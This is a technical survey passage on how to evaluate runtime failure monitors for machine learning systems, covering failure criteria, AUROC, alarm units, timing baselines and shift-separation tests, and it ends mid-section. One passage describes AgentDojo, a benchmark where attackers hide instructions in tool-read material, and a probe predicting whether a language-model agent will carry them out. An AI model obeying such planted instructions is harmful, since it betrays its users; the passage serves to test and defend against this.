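# Evaluating runtime failure monitors for machine learning systems under distribution shift

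## What a runtime failure monitor does and why it is hard to test

A runtime failure monitor runs alongside a deployed machine learning model and raises an alarm when the model's current output is likely to be wrong. Engineers want monitors where a wrong output can injure someone, as in driverless cars, surgical robots and aircraft. The alarm triggers a fallback. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists the common fallbacks: a simpler controller takes over, a human driver takes the wheel, or the vehicle brakes.

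Neural networks need runtime monitors because they return an answer for every input, and a wrong answer often looks just like a right one. Testing before deployment helps, but no test set covers every unusual case. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) therefore treats monitors as a complement to offline testing. It counts only methods that leave the network unchanged as monitors, so adding one does not undo the network's certification.

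### A runway detector and its monitors

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a small object detector on synthetic pictures of landing approaches to find the runway in camera images for a landing aid. For each image, the detector outputs a box around the runway and a confidence score between 0 and 1. In the full system, other software would calculate the aircraft's position from the runway's place in the image, so a badly placed box would make the calculated position wrong. The team counted an output as a failure if it missed the runway or contained a box that did not match the true one closely enough.

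They then put three monitors around the detector. The first compares the aircraft's position and attitude, taken from other sensors, with the approach cone the system was designed for (for instance, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out and rolled by no more than 10 degrees). The second measures simple image properties, such as brightness. The third uses numbers from inside the network.

All three have the same form. A monitor computes a score, a number that is higher when the case is more suspicious, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The approach cone's score has only two values, inside or outside. Most other scores vary continuously, so someone has to choose the threshold. A lower threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more good outputs.

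### Where the score comes from

The score that takes the least extra computation comes from the model's own confidence. A classifier's last layer produces one number zᵢ per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The largest of these is the maximum softmax probability, and one minus it can serve as a score. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed it as a baseline. In the paper's test on handwritten digits, the classifier's confidence averaged 86% on wrong answers and 91% on random noise, so it can't be read as the probability of being right. But a monitor only needs confidence to rank correct answers above wrong ones, and a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 97%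 of the time.

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves every softmax probability pᵢ unchanged but changes the energy score, −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) compares two images fed to a network trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. One image came from that same collection and the other showed a house number. The softmax confidences were 1.0 and 0.99, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. In both cases one logit was much larger than the rest, but it was about 11 for the familiar image and about 7 for the house number. This is a single hand-picked pair, so it shows how the energy score can help but gives little evidence of how often it does.

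Other scores measure how far the network's internal values, its features, lie from those of the training data. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced one such score, the Mahalanobis detector. In its plain form, as restated in *MahaVar* (2026), the detector uses the mean feature vector μ of each class and a single covariance matrix S shared by all classes. For a new input with features h, the score is the smallest value of (h − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ) over the classes. The score includes S because neurons vary together. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) describes a case in which two neuron values each lie in their normal range but their combination is far from anything in training.

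Box abstraction is cruder. In the method Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) present in *Outside the Box*, boxes span the range of values each neuron took in training, and an input whose values fall outside the boxes triggers a warning. The runway team's internal monitor uses box abstraction, with boxes built only from correct detections. The team took this restriction from *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* by Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), who had noticed that a few misclassified training images can greatly enlarge a box.

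A monitor can also examine only the input, without using the model. Dario and colleagues computed brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges for every training image and fitted a distribution to each property. Their monitor raised an alarm when any property of a new image fell in an extreme tail of its distribution. Such checks work well for glare and sensor noise, but they often miss an unfamiliar object in a well-lit scene and don't account for which inputs the particular model can handle.

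Consistency checks look for outputs that cannot all be true. For example, an object that flickers in and out of successive video frames is a warning sign, since real objects do not do that. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) applies a geometric check to a network that locates the four corners of a runway of known shape. The monitor finds the aircraft position and attitude that best fit the four points, projects the true corners into the image from that position and attitude, and raises an alarm if the mismatch is too large for the network's stated uncertainty. However, if all four predicted corners are wrong in the same way, they may fit a false position perfectly, in which case the monitor raises no alarm.

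Finally, an engineer can train a classifier on the model's past failures. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) treats this as a separate family from methods that look for inconsistencies. A recent example is *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026), which monitors a laser-based detector for driving. It counts a frame as a failure if the detector misses at least one road user in the corridor ahead, as happened in 13.5% of the training frames. The monitor receives summaries of the network's internal values over four frames, or 1.5 seconds. On new scenes, it scored a random failed frame above a random good one 70.4% of the time. A feature-distance score did so 61.7% of the time. Detector confidence did so only 43.6% of the time, which is worse than chance, probably because crowded frames contain both more objects to miss and more chances of one very confident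 detection.

### Shifted is not the same as wrong

Clean data resemble the data the developers used to build the model. Shifted data come from a different distribution, and two kinds of shift are common in the literature. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the correct labels keep their meaning. For example, fog or a degraded camera sensor changes how a runway looks in an image, but the correct label is still "runway". With a novel class, the input's true label is not among the model's possible answers, as when a classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" is shown a frog.

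Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs that do not come from the training distribution, whether or not the model errs on them. Out-of-model-scope (OMS) detection, a term from Guérin and colleagues, means flagging the inputs on which this particular model is wrong, whatever distribution they come from. Replace the model with another one trained on the same data and the right OOD alarms stay the same, while the right OMS alarms change. The two definitions disagree in two of four cells:

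| | Output correct | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean input** | No alarm under either definition | Alarm under OMS only |
| **Shifted input** | Alarm under OOD only | Alarm under both |

One of the paper's examples has images in both disputed cells, shifted-but-correct and clean-but-wrong. An image classifier was right on 93.7% of its ordinary test images and on 80.4% of the same images after a moderate increase in brightness. If the brightened images count as shifted, a perfect OOD detector would reject all of them, including the 80.4% that the model classified correctly, and accept every ordinary image, including the 6.3% that it got wrong. Whether the increase in brightness makes an image "shifted" is a matter of judgement, which is one of the paper's criticisms of OOD detection. With novel classes, the shifted-but-correct cell is empty because the model cannot give the right answer,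 but the model can still be wrong on clean images.

Papers use the two terms differently. Guérin and colleagues use them for ways of evaluating a monitor, and the same Mahalanobis score can be evaluated either way. Ferreira and colleagues likewise note that switching from one evaluation to the other changes only the labels on the test cases. Dario and colleagues instead use the terms to classify the monitors themselves, and apply "OMS" to any monitor that uses the network's internal values or outputs. The evaluation sense is more useful here because the source of a score does not determine what it detects.

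### Counting hits and false alarms

Five imaginary landing images are enough to show the standard measures. Let the alarm threshold be 0.5.

| Image | Input | Output | Score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | shifted | wrong | 0.9 | yes |
| B | shifted | correct | 0.6 | yes |
| C | clean | wrong | 0.4 | no |
| D | clean | correct | 0.4 | no |
| E | clean | correct | 0.2 | no |

Sorting the images by what the model did and what the monitor did gives the monitor's confusion matrix:

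| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Output wrong** | detected failure: A | missed failure: C |
| **Output correct** | false alarm: B | correct silence: D, E |

The detection rate is the share of failures that raise an alarm, here 1 of 2, or 50%. The miss rate is the share that don't. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that raise an alarm, here 1 of 3, or 33%. Alarm precision is the share of alarms that coincide with a failure, here 1 of 2, or 50%. Alarm precision depends on both the monitor and the failure rate, which is the share of all cases in which the model fails (2 of 5 here). If the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stay fixed, alarm precision falls as the model gets better.

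These measures all require a threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative case, with ties counting half. If the failures are the positives, image A scores above all three correct images, while image C scores below B, ties with D and scores above E. That gives 4.5 out of 6 pairs, or a failure AUROC of 0.75. If the shifted images are the positives instead, A and B both score above C, D and E, so the monitor has a perfect shift AUROC of 1 despite its mediocre failure AUROC.

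A monitor with a respectable AUROC can also raise too many false alarms to be usable. The 70.4% that Yatbaz and colleagues report is a failure AUROC of 0.704. To catch 95% of the failed frames, their monitor had to raise an alarm on 76% of the good ones.

### Why failures are scarce, and the two tests that remain

Measuring a monitor's detection rate requires examples of failures, and a good model produces few. One network that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. If a model fails once in ten thousand cases, an engineer who wants a hundred failures has to collect about a million cases and check every one. Published studies can make this problem look milder than it is. The runway detector failed on about 20% of its 2,212 test images, which gives about 450 failures, but it was a small research model judged by a strict criterion. A detector fit to guide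 a landing would have to fail far less often, so its monitor would be harder to test.

It is also hard to know when the system has failed because, as Cheng and colleagues stress, nobody has the true answer to compare with the output while the system runs. If the aircraft had a reliable record of where the runway lay in each image, it would not need the detector. Labels come later, usually from people who go through stored recordings by hand, and most recordings are never labelled. A silent failure with no consequences can be logged as a success.

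Conditions that have not occurred yet are the hardest to test. Any training set has few examples of rare conditions, and the ones that matter most may be missing from the test set too. The synthetic runway images contain no information on weather because the tool that generated them cannot control it. Dario and colleagues therefore simulated bad conditions by applying fog, blur, noise and brightness changes to the test images at three strengths. Valentin and colleagues created errors directly by shifting the network's predictions by the equivalent of 184 metres on the ground, copying a mistake they had seen it make. The mismatch score rose clearly for that one kind of mistake.

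There are two ways to test a monitor. A separation test measures how well the score distinguishes clean data from shifted data, and reports a shift AUROC. It needs only two sets of inputs, without any failures or record of whether the model was right, and a few lines of code can turn one clean set into a dozen shifted ones. Direct measurement evaluates how well the score distinguishes the model's failures from its correct outputs, and reports a failure AUROC or a detection rate with its false-alarm rate. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated these as separate problems in 2016 and ran both tests.

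The separation test provides evidence about failures only to the extent that distribution shift and model failure occur together, and experiments have since cast doubt on whether they do. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure failure detection directly, which they say is easy because benchmark datasets have labels and anyone can run the model on them. This is true for benchmarks, but direct measurement is much harder for a system that fails once in ten thousand cases, under conditions nobody has photographed, so the separation test still has appeal for such systems.

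## Deciding what counts as a failure and when an alarm counts

To calculate a detection rate, evaluators must first decide which test cases count as failures, how many alarms one case can raise, and when to read the monitor's score. These choices can change the result more than switching monitors would.

### The failure criterion

A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but many outputs are wrong by degrees. When a network outlines a tooth or a tumour in a medical image, a task called segmentation, its outline never matches the expert's exactly. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) notes that no universal definition of a faulty segmentation exists. Evaluators usually choose a cut-off on the Dice score, which measures how far the predicted region P overlaps the true region G:

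Dice = 2|P ∩ G| / (|P| + |G|)

The Dice score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. If the two regions each cover 100 pixels and share 72, the score is 0.72. That output is a success under a cut-off of 0.70 and a failure under 0.75.

Mim (2026), in *Beyond Ground Truth*, measured the effect on a network that outlines teeth in X-rays. One monitor used only the network's confidence. The other combined confidence with the sharpness of the outline, the number of separate pieces and the size of the region. Neither the 500 test outputs nor the monitors' scores changed between the rows of this table:

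| Dice needed for success | Failures out of 500 | Failure AUROC, combined score | Failure AUROC, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 110 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| 0.65 | 145 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| 0.70 | 187 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| 0.75 | 241 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| 0.80 | 343 | 0.83 | 0.55 |

Under the stricter cut-off, the number of failures triples and the combined score barely changes, while confidence goes from clearly worse than chance to slightly better. Nearly empty outlines probably explain this. When the network finds almost nothing, it assigns high confidence to almost every pixel, so some of its worst outputs get its highest confidence. The stricter cut-off also counts many mediocre outlines as failures, so the nearly empty ones affect the result less.

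Evaluations need a separate rule for empty outputs. *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (2026) monitors a network that outlines polyps in images of the bowel. It runs a second, separately trained network on each image and treats disagreement between the two outlines as suspicious. The study counts a Dice score below 0.50 as a failure. It left out 25 of the 1,248 test images, in which both networks outlined nothing, because empty outlines are too easy to flag. It also reported results without another 177 images in which only the monitored network outlined nothing.

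Leaving out easy cases makes sense for comparing monitors, but a hospital would want them counted, since a polyp that both networks miss is about the worst failure the system can have. These cases are also easy only because the study set the overlap of two empty outlines, which is 0/0, to 0, meaning complete disagreement. If it had chosen 1, which is just as natural, the monitor would have rated all 25 as safe.

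A criterion can also be relative. *Assessing nnU-Net Generalization across Brain Tumor Populations in BraTS-GoAT 2026* (2026) counted the worst tenth of 1,343 tumour segmentations as failures, then repeated the analysis with the worst 5% and the worst 20%. This guarantees enough failures to study, but it fixes the failure rate at 10% no matter how good the model is.

For robots, failure often means running out of time. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) counts an episode (one attempt at a task) as failed if the robot has not finished within a fixed number of steps. This criterion is easy to log, but it doesn't distinguish a slow robot from one that has dropped the object out of reach. It also doesn't identify when the failure began, so nobody can tell whether an alarm came before it.

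### What one alarm covers

The alarm unit is the thing on which the operator counts, and pays for, one alarm. A monitor may score every camera frame, while the cost of a false alarm, such as an aborted landing, falls on the whole approach. Suppose a successful approach gives the monitor n opportunities to raise a false alarm, each with probability p. If the opportunities are independent, the monitor stays silent throughout with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one false alarm is

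1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates the false-alarm rate per unit when each opportunity to raise an alarm has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm. The rate is 22.6% with 5 opportunities, 40.1% with 10 and 64.2% with 20.

Opportunities are rarely independent, because neighbouring frames look alike and tend to cause the same false alarm. Without independence, only bounds remain:

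p ≤ false-alarm rate per unit ≤ min(1, np)

If a monitor has n opportunities to raise a false alarm on a unit, each with probability p, the unit's false alarm rate is at least p, because one alarm is enough to flag the unit. The rate is at most np (up to 1), because the probability that at least one of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities. It equals p if the false alarms always occur together and reaches the upper bound if no two ever do. With ten opportunities at 5%, the rate is between 5% and 50%.

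For long units, the bounds are too wide to be useful. A one-minute approach filmed at ten frames per second has 600 frames, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame could mean that anywhere from 1% to 100% of approaches contain at least one false alarm. Measuring the per-frame rate on more frames would not narrow this range, so the evaluator has to count alarms on whole approaches.

Detections accumulate in the same way, since a monitor can also raise an alarm at many points in a failed episode. Frame-level AUROC therefore doesn't determine episode-level AUROC.

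### When to read the score, and what to compare it with

A correct alarm can come too late to be useful, and the deadline depends on what the alarm triggers. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measured this by saving the complete state of a simulated robot at regular checkpoints and restarting it many times from each one. It counted a checkpoint as recoverable if the estimated chance of success from there was at least one half. In one main condition, the robot failed 66 times. If the robot simply carried on, only 14 of those failures had a recoverable checkpoint, and the last such checkpoint came at a median of step 44 out of 220. With a scripted recovery move, 33 failures had one, and the median rose to step 64.

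One of their monitors counted the time since the robot's arm had last moved appreciably. It detected 88% of the failures, but on average only at step 133. Lateness should be compared with a baseline, as accuracy is, because an alarm at a random time also came after the last recoverable checkpoint in about 73% of the recoverable failures.

A fair baseline gets the same information as the monitor, at the same time. This matters most for monitors that read a network's internal values. Let O be everything the network has received so far, A the internal values it computes from O, and Y the outcome. If A is a fixed function of O, then, as Gao points out, A carries no information about Y beyond what O contains, that is, I(Y; A | O) = 0. A monitor that reads A may still beat a baseline that reads O, because the network has already extracted the relevant features. This shows an advantage over that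 particular baseline, but it is not evidence that the network contains information about Y beyond what is in O.

### Eight fields to fill in beforehand

Gao combines these decisions into an eight-field "Operational Validity Contract", which works well as a checklist. The right-hand column shows Gao's entries for a test on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language-model agent reads through its tools. The monitor reads the agent's internal values and predicts whether the agent will carry out the attacker's instructions.

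| Field | What to fix | AgentDojo test |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The event that the score should predict | The agent carries out the attacker's goal |
| Observability | What a baseline without access to the internals could know at that moment | The visible history, including the planted text |
| Identity | Which cases count as the same and must stay on one side of the split between training and test | The user's task, with the model held fixed |
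| Timing | When to read the score, relative to the action | At the agent's first request after the planted text arrives |
| Unit | What one alarm is charged to | One security case, sampled as ten attempts |
| Comparator | The features, type of model, data and computing power that the baseline may use | Word statistics, details of the tools, and three forecasts from a larger language model |
| Calibration | The cases and the rule that set the threshold | Separate cases, with a rule fixed in advance |
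| Cost | Delay, memory, review work and losses from interventions | Alarms on safe attempts against hits on unsafe ones; cost of interventions not measured |

The identity field is easy to overlook. In another benchmark that Gao used, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the official training set.

Changing any field changes what is measured, so applying a result to a different set of choices requires an extra assumption. For example, the ten-attempt unit suits a system that retries its tasks. Gao counts both false alarms on safe attempts and caught unsafe attempts, even when they occur in the same case. The resulting rates do not apply to an agent that tries once or stops at the first alarm.

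### A clock that looks like a failure monitor

The fields for timing and unit can interact badly. FIPER, a monitor by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm when a robot's observations look unfamiliar and its planned actions are unusually uncertain, with thresholds set on successful episodes. In their evaluation, an alarm at any step flags the whole episode. The main measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of successful episodes without an alarm, so a monitor that flags every episode or none scores 0.5.

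An episode ends as soon as the robot succeeds, but a failing robot often continues to the step limit, so a monitor has more chances to raise an alarm in failed episodes. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, tested how much this matters by replacing the monitor's score with the number of steps elapsed. They applied FIPER's calibration and alarm rules to this step count, which uses no camera or other sensor.

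A clock that raises its alarm after step τ flags exactly the episodes longer than τ. Let S(τ) and F(τ) be the shares of successful and failed episodes that last at most τ steps. The clock's detection rate is 1 − F(τ), and the share of successes it leaves alone is S(τ), so

balanced accuracy = ½[1 + S(τ) − F(τ)]

The best possible clock uses the τ that maximizes S(τ) − F(τ). If D⁺ is that maximum, the ceiling is ½(1 + D⁺). An evaluator can compute this ceiling from episode lengths and outcomes alone, before running any monitor.

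In PushT, a simulated task in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, all 198 failed test episodes ran to the limit of 38 steps, while about 99% of the 102 successes ended earlier. D⁺ is 0.990 and the ceiling 0.995. The calibrated clock reached .971, against .712 for FIPER. Li and colleagues' results for all five tasks were:

| Task | FIPER | Calibrated clock | Ceiling for any clock |
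|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | .661 | .726 | .759 |
| Stacking | .732 | .500 | .992 |
| PushT | .712 | .971 | .995 |
| Pretzel | .850 | .850 | .900 |
| PushChair | .969 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The clock matches or beats FIPER on four of the five tasks. On Stacking it never raised an alarm, because its threshold was set on successful episodes outside the test set and was too high for the test episodes. A lower threshold would have separated successes from failures almost perfectly. Pretzel and PushChair have only 20 test episodes each, so small differences on those tasks mean little.

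These numbers don't show that FIPER itself works like a clock. Of the failures it detected on PushT, it flagged only about a fifth after the step at which the calibrated clock would have raised its alarm. It detected almost as many failures as the clock (98% against 100%) but flagged far more successful episodes (56% against 6%). The clock raised few false alarms because most successful episodes ended before its alarm step.

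Li and colleagues then isolated the cause with GR00T N1.7, a released robot policy that they left unchanged. They ran 816 new simulated episodes, with the analysis planned in advance. When every episode ran for its full length, the clock's balanced accuracy was .500. When they scored the same episodes as if each had stopped at success, it rose to .965 (95% interval .946 to .981). Li and colleagues acknowledge that the design almost guarantees such a rise, since every failure runs to the limit and the threshold comes from the lengths of successes. The experiment does show that actual successes end well before the limit.

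The problem is common. Li and colleagues computed the ceiling for 25 released sets of robot episodes from three projects, and it was at least .76 in 21 of them. In the other four, successful episodes also mostly ran to the limit. In one of these, every episode lasted 50 steps, so the ceiling was .50.

Others had noticed the effect earlier. Römer and colleagues observed that scores accumulated over a whole episode detect failures mainly because failed episodes are longer, and used a short sliding window instead. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that all 262 failures in their data were timeouts, so a simple step counter had a failure AUROC of 1.000. Their monitor of time since the last movement had an AUROC of 0.979 over whole episodes but 0.637 when they used only scores from an early window.

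### Comparing monitors at fixed times

One remedy is to compare monitors at a fixed step L, using only the episodes still running then. The evaluator checks whether the monitor has raised an alarm by step L and labels each episode by how it eventually ended. The clock then gives the same output for every episode, so it scores exactly 0.5.

At a quarter of the maximum episode length, FIPER's balanced accuracy was .547 on Sorting, .601 on Stacking, .533 on PushT and .669 on Pretzel. The PushT figure is statistically indistinguishable from chance, although FIPER scored .712 there over whole episodes. The ranking of monitors can also change. On Sorting, 14 of the 15 pairs among five monitors and the clock swapped order between the quarter-length and whole-episode comparisons, but the evidence for a reversal is weak when the clock is excluded.

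Evaluating at a fixed time excludes the easiest successes, which have already ended, so the remaining episodes are harder as a group. There may also be too few of them. PushChair had only four successes still running at the quarter mark, and Li and colleagues required at least five episodes of each outcome.

Evaluators can instead cut every episode of a task to the length of the shortest one. This removes the clock's advantage within a task, but the advantage can return when they pool several tasks, because tasks differ in both length and failure rate. In one release with ten tasks, the clock still had a pooled AUROC of .587 after such a cut, and a baseline that used only task identity reached .843. A pooled score can thus look good merely because some tasks are harder than others, which is a reason to report results for each task separately.

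Another remedy is to penalise late alarms. Römer and colleagues foresaw that a monitor could achieve high accuracy by waiting until the last step, so they also reported a time-weighted accuracy. This is balanced accuracy, except that a detected failure scores 1 minus the alarm time, as a fraction of the maximum episode length, instead of 1. On this measure the calibrated clock was never significantly better than FIPER, and it was clearly worse on Stacking (.500 against .617) and Pretzel (.498 against .676). Li and colleagues had said in advance that they would count this in the measure's favour.

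The protection is incomplete, because a clock with the best possible alarm step would still beat FIPER on Stacking, with .646, and on PushT, with .570 against .554. That clock is unrealistic, since choosing its step requires knowing the lengths of the test episodes. But FIPER's .554 is still a weak result, because flagging every episode at the first step scores .5, as does flagging none.

FIPER's own figures also benefited from the test data, because FIPER chose the window length and threshold type that gave the best time-weighted accuracy on the test episodes. When Li and colleagues chose them on one half of the episodes and measured time-weighted accuracy on the other half, it fell by .040 on average.

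### Three levels of evidence

A monitor that outperforms a baseline using only elapsed time, when both are compared at a fixed time, may still not have detected anything in the camera image. Li and colleagues distinguish three claims a developer might make about a visual monitor, each needing its own experiment.

The weakest claim is that the monitor improves prediction. This claim requires the monitor to beat a baseline that uses the elapsed time and the robot's positions and actions, on the same running episodes. Li and colleagues first tested this on 416 episodes, but the result was inconclusive because one task had only four successful episodes still running at the quarter mark. Their second test used 1,248 episodes of two tasks. Adding a measure of how unfamiliar the camera image looked raised the AUROC by .0035 (95% interval .0007 to .0062), well short of the .02 they had set beforehand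 as a useful gain. The robot's actions in the baseline already depend on the camera images, so the gain measures only what further analysis of those images adds, not the full value of vision.

Testing the stronger claim that the monitor relies on the visual evidence requires altering the images while keeping the robot's movements fixed. A change in the monitor's output is not enough to support the claim. In a small pilot with 20 real episodes, a score measuring how unfamiliar the images were separated failures from successes with an AUROC of .94. Heavy blurring made the images score as far more unfamiliar but cut the AUROC to .47.

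Operators care most about whether acting on the alarms improves outcomes. Li and colleagues propose, but have not run, an experiment that randomly assigns episodes to a response triggered by either the monitor or a matched clock, then compares task results and costs.

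## Testing whether a monitor separates clean from shifted data

The separation test needs no failures, only clean and shifted inputs, but its result depends heavily on which shifted inputs the evaluator chooses.

### The procedure

1. Set aside clean inputs that played no part in training the model or fitting the monitor.
2. Choose shifted inputs, or make them by altering clean ones.
3. Crop, resize and compress both sets in the same way, so that the score cannot separate them by file format.
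4. Fix the monitor's settings, then score every input.
5. Compute the shift AUROC and the false-alarm rate at 95% detection.

Tuning a monitor's settings on the shifted inputs used to test it would overstate how well it separates them from clean data. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) avoids this in its covariate-shift tests by reusing settings chosen on images of novel classes.

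To find the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, the evaluator lowers the threshold until 95% of the shifted inputs score above it, then measures the share of clean inputs that also score above it. A flagged shifted input counts as a detection and a flagged clean input as a false alarm, whether or not the model's prediction was correct.

This second number is often sobering. Suppose clean scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and shifted scores follow the same distribution moved up by d. Then

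shift AUROC = Φ(d/√2) and false-alarm rate at 95% detection = Φ(1.645 − d),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.90 goes with false alarms on 43% of clean inputs, and 0.95 with 25%. Only at 0.99 does the rate fall to 5%.

Some papers report the reverse quantity under a similar name. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold so that 95% of clean inputs pass, then measures the share of shifted inputs that also pass. The two versions agree in the example above but can differ widely when the clean and shifted scores have different spreads. If the shifted scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 2, the earlier version gives 61% and this one gives 25%.

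This test is useful when failures are few because it can use thousands of clean and shifted inputs. For independent inputs, the standard error of an AUROC of A is at most √(A(1 − A)/k), where k is the size of the smaller group. At an AUROC of 0.75, this bound is about 0.004 with 10,000 clean and 10,000 shifted inputs, but about 0.10 for a test that uses 20 failures as the positives. The bound does not cover 75 altered versions of one photograph, because they are not independent inputs.

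### Choosing the shifted inputs

*ODP-Bench* (2025), which collects 29 shifted datasets, distinguishes synthetic corruptions from real-world shifts. The standard synthetic set for photographs is ImageNet-C, which alters pictures from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes of objects. It applies 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and weather effects, at five severities. Synthetic corruptions let an engineer vary one condition at a time, but simulated fog may not look like real fog. Real shifts, such as pictures from another hospital's scanner or of the same roads in winter, avoid that problem, but several conditions usually change at once.

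Novel classes need the most checking, because a supposedly novel image may show something the model knows. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) cites an audit of popular novel-class sets, which found that more than half the images in some sets contained known objects. Balachandran found a related mistake in a test on scanned documents, which labelled memos as novel even though both the model and the monitor had trained on memos. The monitor correctly rated them as familiar and got a shift AUROC of 0.326. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained, the AUROC was 0.911. An AUROC far below 0.5 is a reason to check the data before concluding that the monitor failed.

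### Severity and distance

Larger shifts are usually easier to detect, so an evaluator can often get a better result by choosing a harsher corruption. Papers describe shifts as near or far, but they have no agreed scale. In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) measured how far shifted images were from ordinary ImageNet photographs in a network's features, and the ranking depended on the layer. In a middle layer, ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sketches and other renditions of known objects, was about half as far away as the mildest corruptions (0.037 against 0.071). In the last layer, it was farther away than every corruption severity except the highest (0.344, against 0.300 at severity 4 and 0.383 at severity 5).

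They also tested many existing scores on the same shifts. ImageNet-V2 consists of new photographs gathered by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. The scores included ViM, which combines logits with a distance in feature space; LOF, which compares the density of features around an input with the density around its neighbours; and PaDiM, which models the distribution of features in clean images.

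| Shift AUROC | ImageNet-V2 | AI-generated images | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Energy | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| ViM | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| LOF | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| PaDiM | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

All 26 scores of these kinds in the full comparison were close to chance on ImageNet-V2, between 0.50 and 0.59. Six passed 0.80 on ImageNet-R and four passed it on ImageNet-C, but none passed it on both, so an evaluator who used only ImageNet-R would have picked a different best score from one who used only ImageNet-C.

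Some monitors detect near shifts well. DisCoPatch, a detector trained to tell real images from synthetic ones, scored 0.91 on ImageNet-V2, a near shift, but only 0.72 on ImageNet-R.

Novel classes also vary in how hard they are to detect. In Guglielmo and Masana (2026), *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.72 on SSB-Hard, a set of classes similar to ImageNet's, and 0.91 on iNaturalist, a set of plant photographs that are less like ImageNet's images.

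### Which shifted inputs count as positive

The basic test counts every shifted input as a positive, including those the model still handles. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASTE*, instead designed a score to respond to a shift only if the model is sensitive to it. Let p be the density of the training inputs, q that of the shifted inputs and f the model's output. The average of their score over the shifted inputs is

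−E_q[∇f(X) · ∇log(q(X)/p(X))]

The first gradient points in the direction that changes the model's output fastest, and the second describes how the inputs have shifted. If the two are perpendicular everywhere, the average is zero however large the shift. Kozyra and Reinert simulated shifts in different directions. Both the model's error and this average peaked when the shift followed the model's sensitive direction, while a score based only on input density hardly varied with direction. A separation test that counts all those shifts as positives would favour the density score.

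Full-spectrum evaluation labels both clean and covariate-shifted inputs of known classes as in-distribution, and treats only inputs from novel classes as positives. An alarm on a sketch of a cat is therefore a false alarm if cats are one of the model's training classes.

The full-spectrum evaluation is much harder than the standard one. In Guglielmo and Masana's ImageNet results, averaged over five novel-class sets, the AUROC drops from 0.82 to 0.68 for the maximum softmax probability and from 0.84 to 0.67 for the energy score. On SSB-Hard, the AUROC of a nearest-neighbour distance drops from 0.63 to 0.44, which means it tended to score altered pictures of known objects as more unusual than new objects.

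The size of the drop depends partly on the mix. If a share w of the in-distribution inputs is clean, then

full-spectrum AUROC = w · A_clean + (1 − w) · A_shifted,

where A_clean and A_shifted are the AUROCs of novel inputs against clean and against shifted known-class inputs. With equal numbers of each, the energy score's two results would imply an A_shifted of about 0.49, which is chance. A larger share of clean images would raise the reported figure without any change to the monitor.

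Full-spectrum labels suit a classifier that is meant to handle sketches and fog. They don't show whether it classifies such images correctly, since a known object counts as a negative even when the model gets it wrong. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) counts shifted images of known classes as in-distribution in one set-up. In another, it labels them "closed-set OOD" to separate them from images of other classes. An AUROC is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states which inputs were the positives.

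### When every image is corrupted

Most novel-class tests compare clean pictures of known objects with clean pictures of new ones, but in real fog both would be foggy. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied each of 15 types of corruption, at the highest severity, to both sets of pictures and tested how well the scores identified the novel classes.

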